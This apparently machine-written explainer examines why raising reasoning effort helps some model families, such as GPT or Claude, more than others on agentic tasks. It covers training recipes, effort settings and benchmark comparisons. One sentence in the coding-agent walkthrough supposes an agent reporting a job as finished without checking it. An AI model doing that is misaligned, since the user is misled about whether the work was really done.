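# Why inference-time reasoning helps some model families but not others

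## Reasoning models, agents and the question of family differences

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the text before it. Running a trained model is called inference. In inference-time reasoning, the model writes out its working before answering, so the rest of its output can build on the intermediate results. The leading labs now train their models to reason at length and let users choose how much reasoning to pay for. Many users run these models as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, and the benefit of extra reasoning on such tasks seems to differ from one lab's models to another's.

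### Where reasoning models came from

Reasoning tokens are the text a model generates to work through a problem before it answers or acts. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, warns against taking the word "reasoning" literally. It means only that the model writes out intermediate steps, whether or not they resemble human thought.

Users often see little of the trace. Developers who use Claude, Anthropic's line of models, can request a summary of the reasoning or omit it from the reply, but they pay for the full text either way, according to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*. In the company's sample reply, 312 of the 348 output tokens are reasoning, so about nine tenths of the billed output is text the customer may never read.

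In 2022, researchers found that prompting a model with "Let's think step by step" could improve its answers to complex problems. OpenAI then trained a model to do this. *Learning to reason with LLMs*, published in September 2024, announced o1, whose chain of thought, or working, OpenAI had improved by reinforcement learning. In this method, the model makes attempts, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States, o1 solved 74% of the problems on average with one attempt at each, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o solved 12%. o1's AIME accuracy also rose with the computing power used in training and with the computing power used while answering. OpenAI plotted computing power on a logarithmic scale in both cases, so each step to the right multiplies the amount used.

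OpenAI said little about the method. About four months later the Chinese lab DeepSeek published a recipe. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from an ordinary language model and gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program could check. For each question the researchers sampled 16 answers from the current model. A mathematical answer had to match the known result, and code had to pass a set of tests. A second reward, with equal weight, went to answers that kept the reasoning and the final result in separately marked places. The training algorithm then turned each answer's total reward $r_i$ into an "advantage" by comparing it with the rest of its group of $G$ answers:

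$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training made answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are right and all 16 have the correct format, each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are instead right, or all 16 wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

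The reward did not depend on the length or quality of the reasoning, but over the training run the model's AIME accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% and its responses grew steadily longer. The responses began to include checks and second attempts, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent. Late in the run, the researchers doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped.

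This history gives a reason to expect differences between labs' models. A model learns how to reason, and for how long, from the problems its lab chose and the way the lab scored them. DeepSeek's recipe began with questions that have one checkable answer. Success on such questions doesn't guarantee that more reasoning will help when a model has to search the web or repair a large program. Two labs with different training problems could easily produce models that use extra tokens differently.

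### The effort setting

o1's successors let the user choose. An effort setting is the control by which a user asks a model to reason less or more. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, give the typical range as none, low, medium, high, extra high and max. The underlying model stays the same at every level. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, Raschka counted three sizes with roughly five or six settings each, so a score for "GPT-5.6" could belong to any of fifteen or more configurations.

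The named levels do not correspond to fixed amounts of reasoning. Anthropic's *Effort* describes its setting as a behavioural signal, not a strict token budget. At lower effort, Claude also makes fewer and terser tool calls, so the setting affects more than reasoning. This hardly matters for a single exam question, but it matters a good deal when the model has to act.

### One task through the loop

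An agent is a model run in a loop in which it acts through tools, receives the result and produces its next action. The software around the model, called the harness or sometimes the scaffold, runs the loop, supplies the tools and manages what text the model receives. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about agents, though, uses "coding agent" to mean the harness itself.

ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* gives the example of a user who asks OpenAI's coding agent Codex to fix a bug in the "auth module", the part of a program that checks who is logging in. The harness first places the user's request in a longer set of written instructions for the model, as OpenAI explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The model then has its first opportunity to reason, before it has received any of the code. It can work out which files probably matter and whether to run the tests first.

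The model then outputs a tool call, a piece of text that requests an action such as opening a file. The harness opens the file, adds its contents to the text and sends everything back to the model, which can reason again after this and every later result. The model reads several files and runs the existing tests to find out what fails. It edits the code and runs the tests again. A linter, a program that checks code for stylistic and simple logical faults, reports an error, so the model fixes it and runs the tests once more. Reasoning between these calls can catch a wrong guess about the cause of the bug that reasoning at the start could not have caught, because the evidence did not exist yet.

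The model has a last opportunity to reason before it gives its final answer. Once the tests pass, it can check whether the change does what the user asked for, or report the job as finished without checking.

Reasoning is not always spread evenly across these points. Anthropic reports that the first request after a new user message typically contains most of Claude's reasoning, that later requests may contain none even at the highest settings, and that the amount tends to shrink as a conversation grows. It also notes that developers using Claude Sonnet 5.5 can turn off reasoning before the first action while keeping it between tool calls. Two runs with the same total number of reasoning tokens may therefore have used them at different points, such as one on a plan and the other on test results.

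The number of steps is not fixed either. According to Anthropic, Claude reasons for longer, makes more tool calls and checks more of its work at higher effort. Each pass through the loop also sends the accumulated text back to the model, so Sun and colleagues attribute the extra computation both to more computation within each call and to more calls. Because an effort setting changes several behaviors at once, a rise in an agent's success rate does not show which of them produced it.

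Researchers study the trajectory, the full record of one agent run, including its reasoning, actions and tool outputs. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026), a series of coding tests from the project behind the web framework Ruby on Rails, published 792 runs with every model turn, command and output. When a lab hides the raw reasoning, outsiders may see only a summary of it or a token count, but they can still see the actions, which can be revealing. For example, the model GLM 5.3 ran the test suite about 20 times per task, while most models ran it 3 to 6 times, but it did not solve more tasks as a result.

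### What a family name covers

A model family is the set of models from one lab that share a name and a line of development, such as Claude, GPT, Gemini (Google) or Qwen (Alibaba). A generation is one release within a family, such as Claude 4.5 or Claude 4.6. Most generations come in several named sizes. Claude models include Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, and GPT-5.6 comes in Sol, Terra and Luna.

Models with the same family name can perform very differently. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026), a study of models that control robots, used the same harness throughout and measured success rates of 35.2% for Claude Opus 4.5, 51.6% for the small Claude Haiku 5.5 and 82.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Extra reasoning raised the success rate of any Claude model by at most 17.2 percentage points, so the choice of Claude model mattered far more in this test than the choice of reasoning effort.

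Even within a family, the same effort setting can produce different amounts of reasoning. Anthropic advises developers to test again when they move from Claude Sonnet 5 to Sonnet 5.5 for this reason. Defaults also differ: Opus 5 defaults to high effort and Opus 5.5 to medium. Users cannot turn reasoning off in Opus 5.5, so researchers cannot compare no reasoning with high effort on it, as they can on some other models.

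Claude and GPT models therefore differ in many ways at once: the problems and rewards used in training, model size, the calibration of effort levels, the default effort level, and working habits as agents. Kryukov and Petrov noticed one difference in habits among the failed runs. Only a quarter of Claude Fable 5's failed runs touched the files where the fix belonged, while the GPT-5.6 models found the right files in nearly 80% of their failures but repaired them wrongly. Each model failed only a handful of times, and Kryukov and Petrov call the pattern a hint. If the pattern held up, extra reasoning would need to correct different faults in the two families. Comparing Claude with GPT alone cannot separate that explanation from the others, a problem statisticians call confounding.

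### The conflicting reports

In 2025, a commenter in an online discussion of agent tests said that reasoning helped OpenAI's models on agentic software tasks but not Anthropic's. By February 2026, the pattern appeared to have reversed. In *Anthropic is the only frontier lab where more reasoning helps performance*, FutureSearch tested agents on web research and found that higher effort helped only the two Claude 4.6 models, not the older Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Flash. In September, Kryukov, Petrov and Baygeldin (2026) raised effort to the maximum on a set of coding tasks in *Agents on Rails*, and the GPT models again gained most, while the Claude models gained little or nothing. The February and September tests had no models in common, and they differed in their tasks and in the settings they compared. Later tests found gains across model families. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), which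 tests agents that work with company data, each increase in effort helped both GPT-6 and Claude models. In the robot study, every model gained from reasoning, and the Claude models gained most.

Buyers choose effort settings based on such reports, so they need to know which results apply to them. FutureSearch told users of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash to pick the lowest effort. In an earlier post, *Higher effort settings in LLMs can reduce accuracy*, the company had calculated that high effort on Claude Opus 4.5 cost 47% more per task for practically the same score. Buyers can rarely discover this on their own. Sun and colleagues call reasoning effort a "credence good", an economics term for a good whose value the customer cannot judge even after using it. A successful run doesn't show whether a cheaper setting would have done as well. Labs misjudge the choice too. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered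 the default effort of its coding agent, Claude Code, from high to medium to cut long waits. After users objected, it restored the old default in April and said that lowering it had been the wrong tradeoff.

Evaluators can understate a model's ability by testing it at the wrong effort level. Kryukov and Petrov ran their first rounds at each provider's default, a simple and defensible rule. However, on the harder tasks of the September test, GPT-5.6 Luna completed none of 60 runs at its default and 16 at max. Anyone who saw only the default score would have concluded that the model could not do this kind of work. The research group Epoch AI avoids this problem by listing each effort level separately for CursorBench, a coding benchmark.

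Forecasters have the broadest stake, since many of them assume that reasoning improves capability in general. The Alignment Forum essay *o1 a technical primer* called o1 evidence of a new scaling law by which developers can "exchange inference-time compute for better decisions", and concluded that one of the last hard barriers to human-level general AI had fallen. On that view, a forecaster can predict gains in ability from growth in computing power, whoever built the model. However, OpenAI's original plots showed only one model on one mathematics exam. If the return on extra reasoning depends on the model's generation or the kind of work, forecasters need a separate curve for each, and an average over labs could be wrong for every lab.

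## How each lab builds its effort setting

A forecaster who draws a separate curve for each model family has to know what the effort settings on the horizontal axis mean. OpenAI's open models respond to a keyword, Qwen3 stops reasoning at a token count, and DeepSeek trained different specialists for different modes. "High" therefore means something different in each case, and two models set to "high" are not necessarily comparable.

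### The published recipes

OpenAI has published a little about the effort setting in gpt-oss, two models with downloadable weights. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), users choose the level by putting a line such as "Reasoning: low" in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation. OpenAI trained the models to support low, medium and high levels, and a higher level lengthens the average chain of thought. The card describes this training in three sentences and leaves out the reward. It describes no mechanism that counts tokens for the models, which have learned to associate the word for each level with a typical length.

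Qwen3's reasoning can be limited from outside the model. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, counts reasoning tokens and stops the reasoning when it reaches a budget, and the model then has to answer from what it has written so far. Docker's *Thinking / Reasoning*, a guide to its agent tool, gives the budget for local models as 8,192 tokens at "medium" and 16,384 at "high". The budget is only a maximum, so if Qwen3 would have finished after 3,000 tokens anyway, the two settings have the same effect. Two of the engines that Docker lists have no such control and ignore the setting without warning.

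DeepSeek's recipe has more stages. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) sets out three modes, called Non-think, Think High and Think Max. The researchers trained specialist models for them by reinforcement learning, giving each mode its own length penalty (a deduction from the reward for long output) and its own context window (the most text the model can handle at once). They then combined more than ten specialists into one model by distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate its teachers. The student writes its own attempts, and training pulls its probabilities for each next token towards those of the specialists:

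$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, D_{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_{E_i}$ is specialist number $i$, $w_i$ is the weight the researchers give that specialist, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far apart the student's and specialist's probabilities are. Think Max also has an instruction at the start of the system prompt, which includes the phrase "Absolute maximum with no shortcuts permitted" and a request to write out every rejected hypothesis. Think High and Think Max therefore differ in both their training target and their prompt.

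Moonshot AI, another Chinese lab, seems to have taken a similar route. According to *Kimi K3*, a set of independent notes on that model's technical report, Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train nine experts, divided by domain and effort level, and then distilled from several teachers. For the previous generation, according to the blog summary *Kimi K2*, Moonshot capped the tokens in each training attempt based on the type of task, so a hard problem could get more tokens than a simple one.

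Thinking Machines, an American lab, trained its model Inkling with a continuous effort setting. During reinforcement learning, the researchers stated an effort level in the system message and adjusted the penalty per token, so the model learned to use different amounts of reasoning at different levels. In Thinking Machines' *Thinking effort*, the setting is any number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. "Medium" is 0.6, "high" is 0.9 and "xhigh" is 0.99. The lab warns that services offering Inkling through an OpenAI-style or Anthropic-style interface may translate these names into other numbers.

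Inkling's reasoning also became terser during training, dropping grammatical words but remaining comprehensible. Thinking Machines attributes the change to pressure for efficiency, since no reward targeted the style. A thousand tokens of terse notes can contain more reasoning steps than a thousand tokens of full sentences, so two model families that use the same number of tokens don't necessarily do the same amount of reasoning.

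Labs and researchers have tried several other methods:

- *K2-V2* (2025), an open model unrelated to Kimi K2, comes with a fine-tuning dataset of mixed reasoning efforts, from which a model can learn levels by imitation.
- Seed-OSS, an open model from ByteDance, can keep a running account of its budget. In an example from *HRBench* (2026), the model notes in the middle of its reasoning that it has used 200 tokens and has 800 left.
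- Kleinman, Trager and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a chosen fraction of their average reasoning length, because a user who sets an absolute number has to know in advance how hard the question is.

It is also unclear whether a lower setting makes the model reason more efficiently or only makes it stop sooner. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) tested this in gpt-oss by pairing low-effort and high-effort runs on the same question and comparing them after equal amounts of reasoning. They used 198 questions from the science test GPQA Diamond and 500 from the broader MMLU-Pro. If the setting only changes when the model stops, low-effort and high-effort runs should do equally well at the same token count.

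### How a price per token sets the length

A simple reward shows how such training works. It is a generic form, and each lab's formula may differ:

$$r = c - \lambda L$$

The term $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $L$ is the number of reasoning tokens, and $\lambda$ is the penalty per token. If $p(L)$ is the chance of a correct answer after $L$ tokens, the expected reward is $p(L) - \lambda L$. When $p(L)$ rises smoothly but at a decreasing rate, the expected reward peaks where $p'(L) = \lambda$, because there the gain in the chance of success from one more token equals the penalty for it.

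In an invented example, the chance of solving a problem rises from 40% after 1,000 tokens to 86% after 16,000. The table shows the expected reward under three penalties per 1,000 tokens, with the best length for each in bold.

| Reasoning tokens | Chance of success | Reward at price 0.05 | Reward at price 0.01 | Reward at price 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.350 | 0.390 | 0.398 |
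| 2,000 | 0.60 | 0.500 | 0.580 | 0.596 |
| 4,000 | 0.75 | **0.550** | 0.710 | 0.742 |
| 8,000 | 0.83 | 0.430 | **0.750** | 0.814 |
| 16,000 | 0.86 | 0.060 | 0.700 | **0.828** |

At the highest per-token penalty, going from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens raises the chance of success by 0.08 but adds 0.20 to the total penalty, so training favors stopping at 4,000. At the lowest, the same step adds only 0.008 to the total penalty, so training favors continuing to 8,000. A lab could label these three per-token penalties, from highest to lowest, as low, medium and high effort. If another lab used the same labels for penalties ten times smaller, its "low" setting would produce longer reasoning than the first lab's "medium".

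The mix of training problems matters as well. With a price per token, a group of attempts that all succeed no longer has zero advantages under the DeepSeek-R1 formula. The rewards differ only in length, and each advantage becomes

$$A_i = -\frac{L_i - \text{mean}(L)}{\text{std}(L)}$$

On problems the model always solves, the size of the length penalty cancels out, so a tiny penalty pushes towards short answers as hard as a large one. The size matters only on problems where some attempts succeed and others fail. Two labs could therefore use the same penalty and still end up with different reasoning lengths because one trained on more easy problems.

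A token budget creates different incentives from a per-token penalty. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) gives the model several problems in a row and one shared token budget. Extra reasoning on one problem doesn't lower the reward unless it leaves too few tokens to answer another, whereas a per-token penalty lowers the reward for every added token, useful or not. *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) trains a controller that steers another model's reasoning, and warns that a penalty for going over budget rewards the controller for giving up early on unsolved questions. It therefore also penalizes wrong answers that leave much of the budget unused.

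### Why a higher setting can still lose

Nothing in the reward enforces the invented problem's assumption that more reasoning always raises the chance of success. Training scores each attempt and improves the average over many problems. It doesn't penalize a high-effort attempt for doing worse than a low-effort one on the same problem. If long reasoning leads the model to abandon a correct first answer on a few problems, gains on the others can outweigh the loss. For kinds of tasks absent from training, no reward has shaped the setting at all.

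According to OpenAI's figures, raising gpt-oss-20b's reasoning effort from medium to high improved some scores and lowered others. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 80.0% to 92.1%. On the airline part of Tau-Bench, where an agent uses tools to handle customers' requests, its score fell from 42.6% to 38.0%, though this may be due to chance because the test has only 50 tasks. Its score also fell on the hard version of HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, from 12.9 to 10.8.

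Developers' tests can also show steadier gains from higher effort than outside tests do. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that accuracy and output length both rise steadily with effort, on agent tasks as well as reasoning problems. On the company-data tasks in *Argo-Bench*, the same model scored 21.6 at low effort, 20.5 at high effort and 25.4 at maximum effort.

A penalty on each token should at least keep the model from using many tokens on easy problems at high effort, since further reasoning gains nothing there. Sun and colleagues looked for this effect but found that effort behaved more like a fixed multiplier on computation than a budget that the model adjusts to the task's difficulty. Thinking Machines acknowledges that a larger value of its own setting doesn't guarantee a longer or more accurate response on any given question.

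### Levels, defaults and the off switch

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose much less about how they train their commercial models, but they document the effort controls. Docker's guide covers models up to GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3. OpenAI has changed its effort levels between generations. GPT-5.2 introduced "xhigh", and GPT-5.6 added "none" and "max" and dropped "minimal". The default is medium.

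Anthropic changed how developers control reasoning. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, developers set a number of reasoning tokens, from 1,024 to 32,768 in Docker's tool. Since Opus 4.6, they have used adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how much to reason, guided by the effort level. FutureSearch's February test compared Opus 4.5 with two 4.6 models, so it probably included both kinds of control.

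Google also switched from token budgets to named levels. In Gemini 2.5, a budget of 0 turns reasoning off and −1 lets the model set the amount. Gemini 3 Flash has four named levels, while Gemini 3 Pro has only low and high.

In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) checked the OpenAI and Anthropic rules in July by reading the documentation for seven models and sending 19 test requests. The three GPT-5.6 models reported medium effort when the request did not specify a level. Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 default to high effort. Fable 5 rejected a request to turn reasoning off. According to Anthropic's documentation, if a developer leaves out the separate thinking field, Opus 4.8 does not reason and Sonnet 5 reasons adaptively. Moon could not confirm this difference from the test replies, because they look the same whether a model skips reasoning on its own or has it turned off.

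The following table combines Docker's and Moon's findings with the documentation from Thinking Machines and Moonshot AI's *Reasoning Effort*.

| Model | Levels | Default | Can the user turn reasoning off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | none, low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium | Yes, with "none" |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | high effort, reasoning off | Yes, with a separate field |
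| Claude Fable 5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | high | No |
| Gemini 3 Flash | minimal, low, medium, high | set by the model | No |
| Kimi K3 | low, high, max | max | No |
| Inkling | any number from 0 to just under 1 | 0.9 | Not reliably; 0 only discourages it |

Moonshot AI has kept the same three levels and the same default for the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro. Some services accept a level that the model lacks and quietly substitute another, so evaluators may unknowingly compare a setting with itself. *Argo-Bench* found that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash treat medium as high, GLM 5.3 Flash treats both low and medium as high, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max treat extra-high as high.

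The labs also differ in what the setting controls. Docker presents OpenAI's and Google's levels as amounts of reasoning. Anthropic's effort setting also affects tool calls, and Moon found that Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 accept high effort with reasoning turned off, which would be pointless if effort controlled only reasoning. High effort on those models can therefore mean more thorough visible work with no separate reasoning.

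Software between the user and the model can make this worse. When a user of Docker's tool picks "none", the tool sends no thinking setting. Docker warns that the o-series and GPT-5 through GPT-5.5 still reason internally in that case. Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 presumably would too, since both reason when a request omits the setting. Someone who used the tool to compare "none" with "high" on these models would find almost no effect of reasoning, because the model reasoned both times.

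### Moon's test of two nominally equal settings

Moon argues that buyers purchase a dated contract consisting of the model, the effort setting (or its omission), the output limit, the prompt and the prices at the time. To test one of these terms, Moon compared Claude Sonnet 5 with effort set to high against the same model with effort left out. Anthropic documents high as the default. Moon ran each of the 30 AIME 2026 problems five times with each configuration, for 150 calls per configuration, all on July 18, 2026. Moon fixed the statistical plan before looking at any results.

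| Sonnet 5 on AIME 2026 | Effort set to high | Effort left out |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 139 of 150 | 137 of 150 |
| Mean cost per call | $0.080 | $0.070 |
| Median cost per call | $0.042 | $0.041 |
| Cost per correct answer | $0.087 | $0.077 |

Setting the default explicitly cost about 15% more per call, a difference of 1.03 cents (95% interval 0.20 to 1.97). Accuracy differed by 1.3 percentage points (interval −2.7 to +4.7), so Moon detected no gain but could not rule out a modest one. The median costs were almost equal, so most of the extra cost must come from a minority of expensive calls.

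Moon's program always queued the high-effort call before its partner, so the order of the calls or a brief change in the service could have produced the gap. The result therefore doesn't prove that the explicit setting makes Sonnet 5 reason more, but it does show how much two supposedly identical settings can differ on one day. It also doesn't test low effort against high.

Results can vary widely under a single setting. With effort set to high, Sonnet 5's five attempts at problem 11 ranged in cost from less than a tenth of a cent to 39 cents, a factor of about 600, and included both wrong and correct answers. With effort left out, all five attempts were cheap and wrong. Moon picked this problem after seeing the results, so it doesn't show how common such variation is.

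Different default effort settings can skew comparisons between families. A test that raises each model from its default to its maximum starts GPT-5.6 at medium but Claude Fable 5 at high. Because its effort increases by more, GPT-5.6 could gain more even if both families responded identically to every step.

### Reasoning in visible text

If a difference remains after an evaluator has matched the settings as well as possible, one explanation is that some models learned in training to reason in the visible text they write between tool calls. For example, an agent might write that a test fails because sessions expire too early, then open the file that sets the time limit. Every later token can build on that sentence just as it could on hidden reasoning, so a separate reasoning phase would add little.

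Labs train their models to reason in different places. OpenAI taught gpt-oss to mix its chain of thought with tool calls and messages to the user, which can lay out a longer plan. When reasoning is on, DeepSeek-V4's tool instructions require the model to finish its reasoning in a marked section before any tool call. Turning reasoning off should remove more of the reasoning from a model that keeps it all in the marked section than from one that spreads it through visible messages.

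The best evidence that agents can make up for missing reasoning comes from Sun and colleagues. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, it averaged 21.5 model calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort, and the runs without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much. Luna evidently made up for the missing reasoning with more calls, but those calls may have been trial and error rather than written reasoning. The idea that Claude gains less from a reasoning phase because it reasons more in visible text is still conjecture, and those who propose it usually assume that Luna's family, unlike Claude, needs that phase.

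The explanation also covers only the step from no reasoning to some. It can't readily account for the September results from *Agents on Rails*, because GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 both reason at their default settings, and the testers raised effort from there to the maximum.

### Reasoning learned during tool use

Another explanation is the difference in training tasks. A model trained by reinforcement learning to reason while using tools may gain more from effort on agentic tasks than one trained mainly on single-turn problems, where it reasons once and answers. *From Reasoning to Agentic Thinking*, an essay from early 2026, argues that an agent has to decide when to stop reasoning and act, which tool to use, and how to revise a failed plan, while a model can mostly avoid these decisions on single-turn problems.

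Training a model to make them well is harder. A run of 50 actions may get only one reward at the end, which doesn't identify the action that mattered. The essay cites the RAGEN study of agent training, which found that without finer-grained rewards for reasoning, "agent reasoning hardly emerges".

The published results are consistent with this explanation but don't test it. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to reason and to use tools. Raising the effort setting from low to high increased gpt-oss-120b's score from 47.9% to 62.4% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of real software repairs, and from 49.4% to 67.8% on the retail part of Tau-Bench. OpenAI published no version of the model trained without tools, so the gain might have been just as large without that training. Thinking Machines trained Inkling in a variety of harnesses and shuffled the available tools, but it also published no version without this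 training for comparison. Since labs now commonly train on agent tasks, a current model trained mainly on single-turn problems may be hard to find.

Anthropic may have expanded this kind of training between Opus 4.5 and the 4.6 models, which could explain the contrast FutureSearch found between them. This is a guess about undisclosed training, and it fits poorly with the timing. According to the essay, Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 already reasoned between tool calls, and both are older than Opus 4.5.

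The two explanations can predict opposite results for the same model. Training with tools could make the reasoning between actions more useful, which would increase the gain from higher effort. But if the model learned to put that reasoning in its visible messages, it would keep much of the benefit with the reasoning phase turned off, and the measured effect of effort would shrink.

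## What same-model comparisons of low and high effort found

Deciding between such predictions requires tests that change only a model's effort setting. The resulting change in the model's success rate is the effort effect, and the two settings compared, such as none and high, are the effort contrast. Several groups ran such tests in 2025 and 2026, but they seldom compared the same two settings. As a result, their findings look contradictory when sorted by lab but fit together better when sorted by effort contrast.

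### The remark from 2025

The remark that reasoning helps OpenAI's agents but not Anthropic's appeared in the comments on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. It covered only "agentic software engineering tasks" and was made without supporting data. One reader quoted it and asked "Source?", but apparently got no answer. Another objected that telling Claude Code to "ultrathink" made a difference in everyday use.

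The comments mention GPT-5 as a coming release, so the remark concerns earlier models. Without a source, it is only a hypothesis, but it can be checked against tests published since.

### Four sets of tests

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL; Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine agent benchmarks, with a total of 21,730 runs. It ran some models at two effort levels, giving 36 comparisons in which the model, harness and benchmark were the same. The Claude models ran with reasoning either off or set to "high", which the connecting software converted to a budget of 4,096 tokens. That is an eighth of the largest budget Docker's tool offers for Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI's o4-mini ran at low and high effort. Most results come from a single run per task because repeated runs would have cost too much.

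FutureSearch compared low with high effort on more than 150 web research tasks, such as finding a dataset or checking a fact. Kryukov and colleagues compared each provider's default effort setting with the highest one available. They gave each agent 20 requests for new features in Fizzy, an existing application. Each agent attempted every request three times, so each percentage is based on 60 runs.

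Sun and colleagues ran the most complete comparison, with eight models at three to five effort settings each. Two of their benchmarks test agents. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, and the researchers took 44 software repairs from SWE-Bench Pro. Each model attempted each of these tasks once at each setting. The tasks, prompts, harness and time limits stayed the same across a model's settings, although the four open-weight models got longer time limits than the commercial models. The researchers skipped the commercial models' max setting because of its price.

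The table below gives the main results. The Terminal-Bench rows start from each model's lowest setting with reasoning on and end at the highest setting tested.

| Tasks | Model | Effort contrast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAL benchmarks | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | none to high | rose in 6 of 12 comparisons, fell in 6 |
| HAL benchmarks | Claude Sonnet 4 | none to high | equal in 1 of 2, fell in 1 |
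| HAL benchmarks | Claude Opus 4.1 | none to high | rose in 3 of 10, equal in 1, fell in 6 |
| HAL benchmarks | o4-mini | low to high | rose in 6 of 12, equal in 2, fell in 4 |
| Web research | Claude Opus 4.5 | low to high | 54.9% to 54.8% |
| Web research | Claude Opus 4.6 | low to high | 53.1% to 55.0% |
| Web research | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | low to high | 50.4% to 54.9% |
| Web research | GPT-5 | low to high | 49.6% to 48.1% |
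| Web research | Gemini 3 Flash | low to high | 49.9% to 47.9% |
| Terminal-Bench | GPT-5.6 Luna | low to xhigh | 44 to 63 of 89 tasks |
| Terminal-Bench | GPT-5.6 Terra | low to xhigh | 58 to 66 |
| Terminal-Bench | GPT-5.6 Sol | low to xhigh | 68 to 73 |
| Terminal-Bench | Claude Sonnet 5 | low to xhigh | 51 to 67 |
| Terminal-Bench | DeepSeek V4 Flash | low to max | 50 to 62 |
| Terminal-Bench | Inkling | low to max | 28 to 33 |
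| Terminal-Bench | Kimi K3 | low to max | 69 to 65 |
| Terminal-Bench | GLM-5.2 | high to max | 64 to 64 |
| Fizzy features | GPT-6 Astra | medium to max | 35% to 53% |
| Fizzy features | GPT-5.6 Sol | medium to max | 18% to 28% |
| Fizzy features | GPT-5.6 Luna | medium to max | 0% to 27% |
| Fizzy features | Muse Spark 1.3 | medium to max | 10% to 20% |
| Fizzy features | Gemini 3.8 Flash | medium to high | 28% to 23% |
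| Fizzy features | Claude Fable 5.1 | high to max | 32% to 32% |
| Fizzy features | Claude Opus 5 | high to max | 25% to 32% |
| Fizzy features | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | high to max | 12% to 17% |
| Fizzy features | Grok 4.6 | high to xhigh | 15% to 17% |

### Reasoning off against reasoning on

In the appendix tables of *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, higher reasoning effort reduced accuracy in 17 of 36 comparisons, raised it in 15 and left it unchanged in 4. The results section combines the falls and ties, reporting equal or lower accuracy in 21 comparisons. The abstract refers to "higher reasoning effort reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", but accuracy fell in slightly under half of the comparisons.

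At high effort, the Claude models' scores rose in 9 of 24 comparisons and fell in 13, while o4-mini's rose in 6 of 12 and fell in 4. These totals lean toward the 2025 remark, but the remark was about software engineering, where the results lean the other way. On 50 repairs from SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini fell from 54% to 50% in one harness and from 6% to 2% in another. Claude Opus 4.1 stayed at 54% in the first and rose from 42% to 46% in the second. Claude Sonnet 3.7 gained 4 points in one and lost 2 in the other. No change exceeds two repairs, so these results can't establish the opposite of the remark either.

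o4-mini owes its better record to other kinds of work. On CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, it rose in both harnesses, once from 15.6% to 35.6%. On USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, it rose from 30.9% to 58.0%, the largest gain in the 36 comparisons. That gain has since shrunk. Princeton University's *HAL*, the live version of the leaderboard, now lists o4-mini at 53.1% on low and 64.8% on high, a difference of under 12 points instead of 27. On customer service tasks for an airline, higher effort lowered the scores of Claude Opus 4.1 (from 54% to 32%), Claude Sonnet 3.7 (from 56% to 44%) and o4-mini (from 22% to 18%).

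The appendix contains one much larger effect that is not among the 36 comparisons. On GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, Claude Opus 4 scored 30.3% without reasoning and 64.8% with it in the general-purpose harness. It scored 57.6% without reasoning in a different harness, so the 30.3% may be due more to a poor fit between the model and the general-purpose harness than to the lack of reasoning.

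Turning reasoning on didn't always raise costs. On GAIA, it cut Claude Sonnet 3.7's cost from $415 to $114 in one harness, while accuracy hardly changed. The live leaderboard later added Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose results were also mixed. High effort lowered its GAIA score from 74.5% to 70.9% but raised its software repair score from 68% to 72%, at about the same cost as no reasoning.

Kapoor and colleagues compared Claude with reasoning off and on, but compared o4-mini only with less and more reasoning. Sun and colleagues ran both families with reasoning off, so their data allow a fairer test of the remark. The next table shows how many more or fewer Terminal-Bench tasks each commercial model solved under three effort contrasts.

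| Model | none to high | low to xhigh | high to xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +21 | +19 | +7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +12 | +8 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +17 | +5 | −3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −4 | +16 | +4 |

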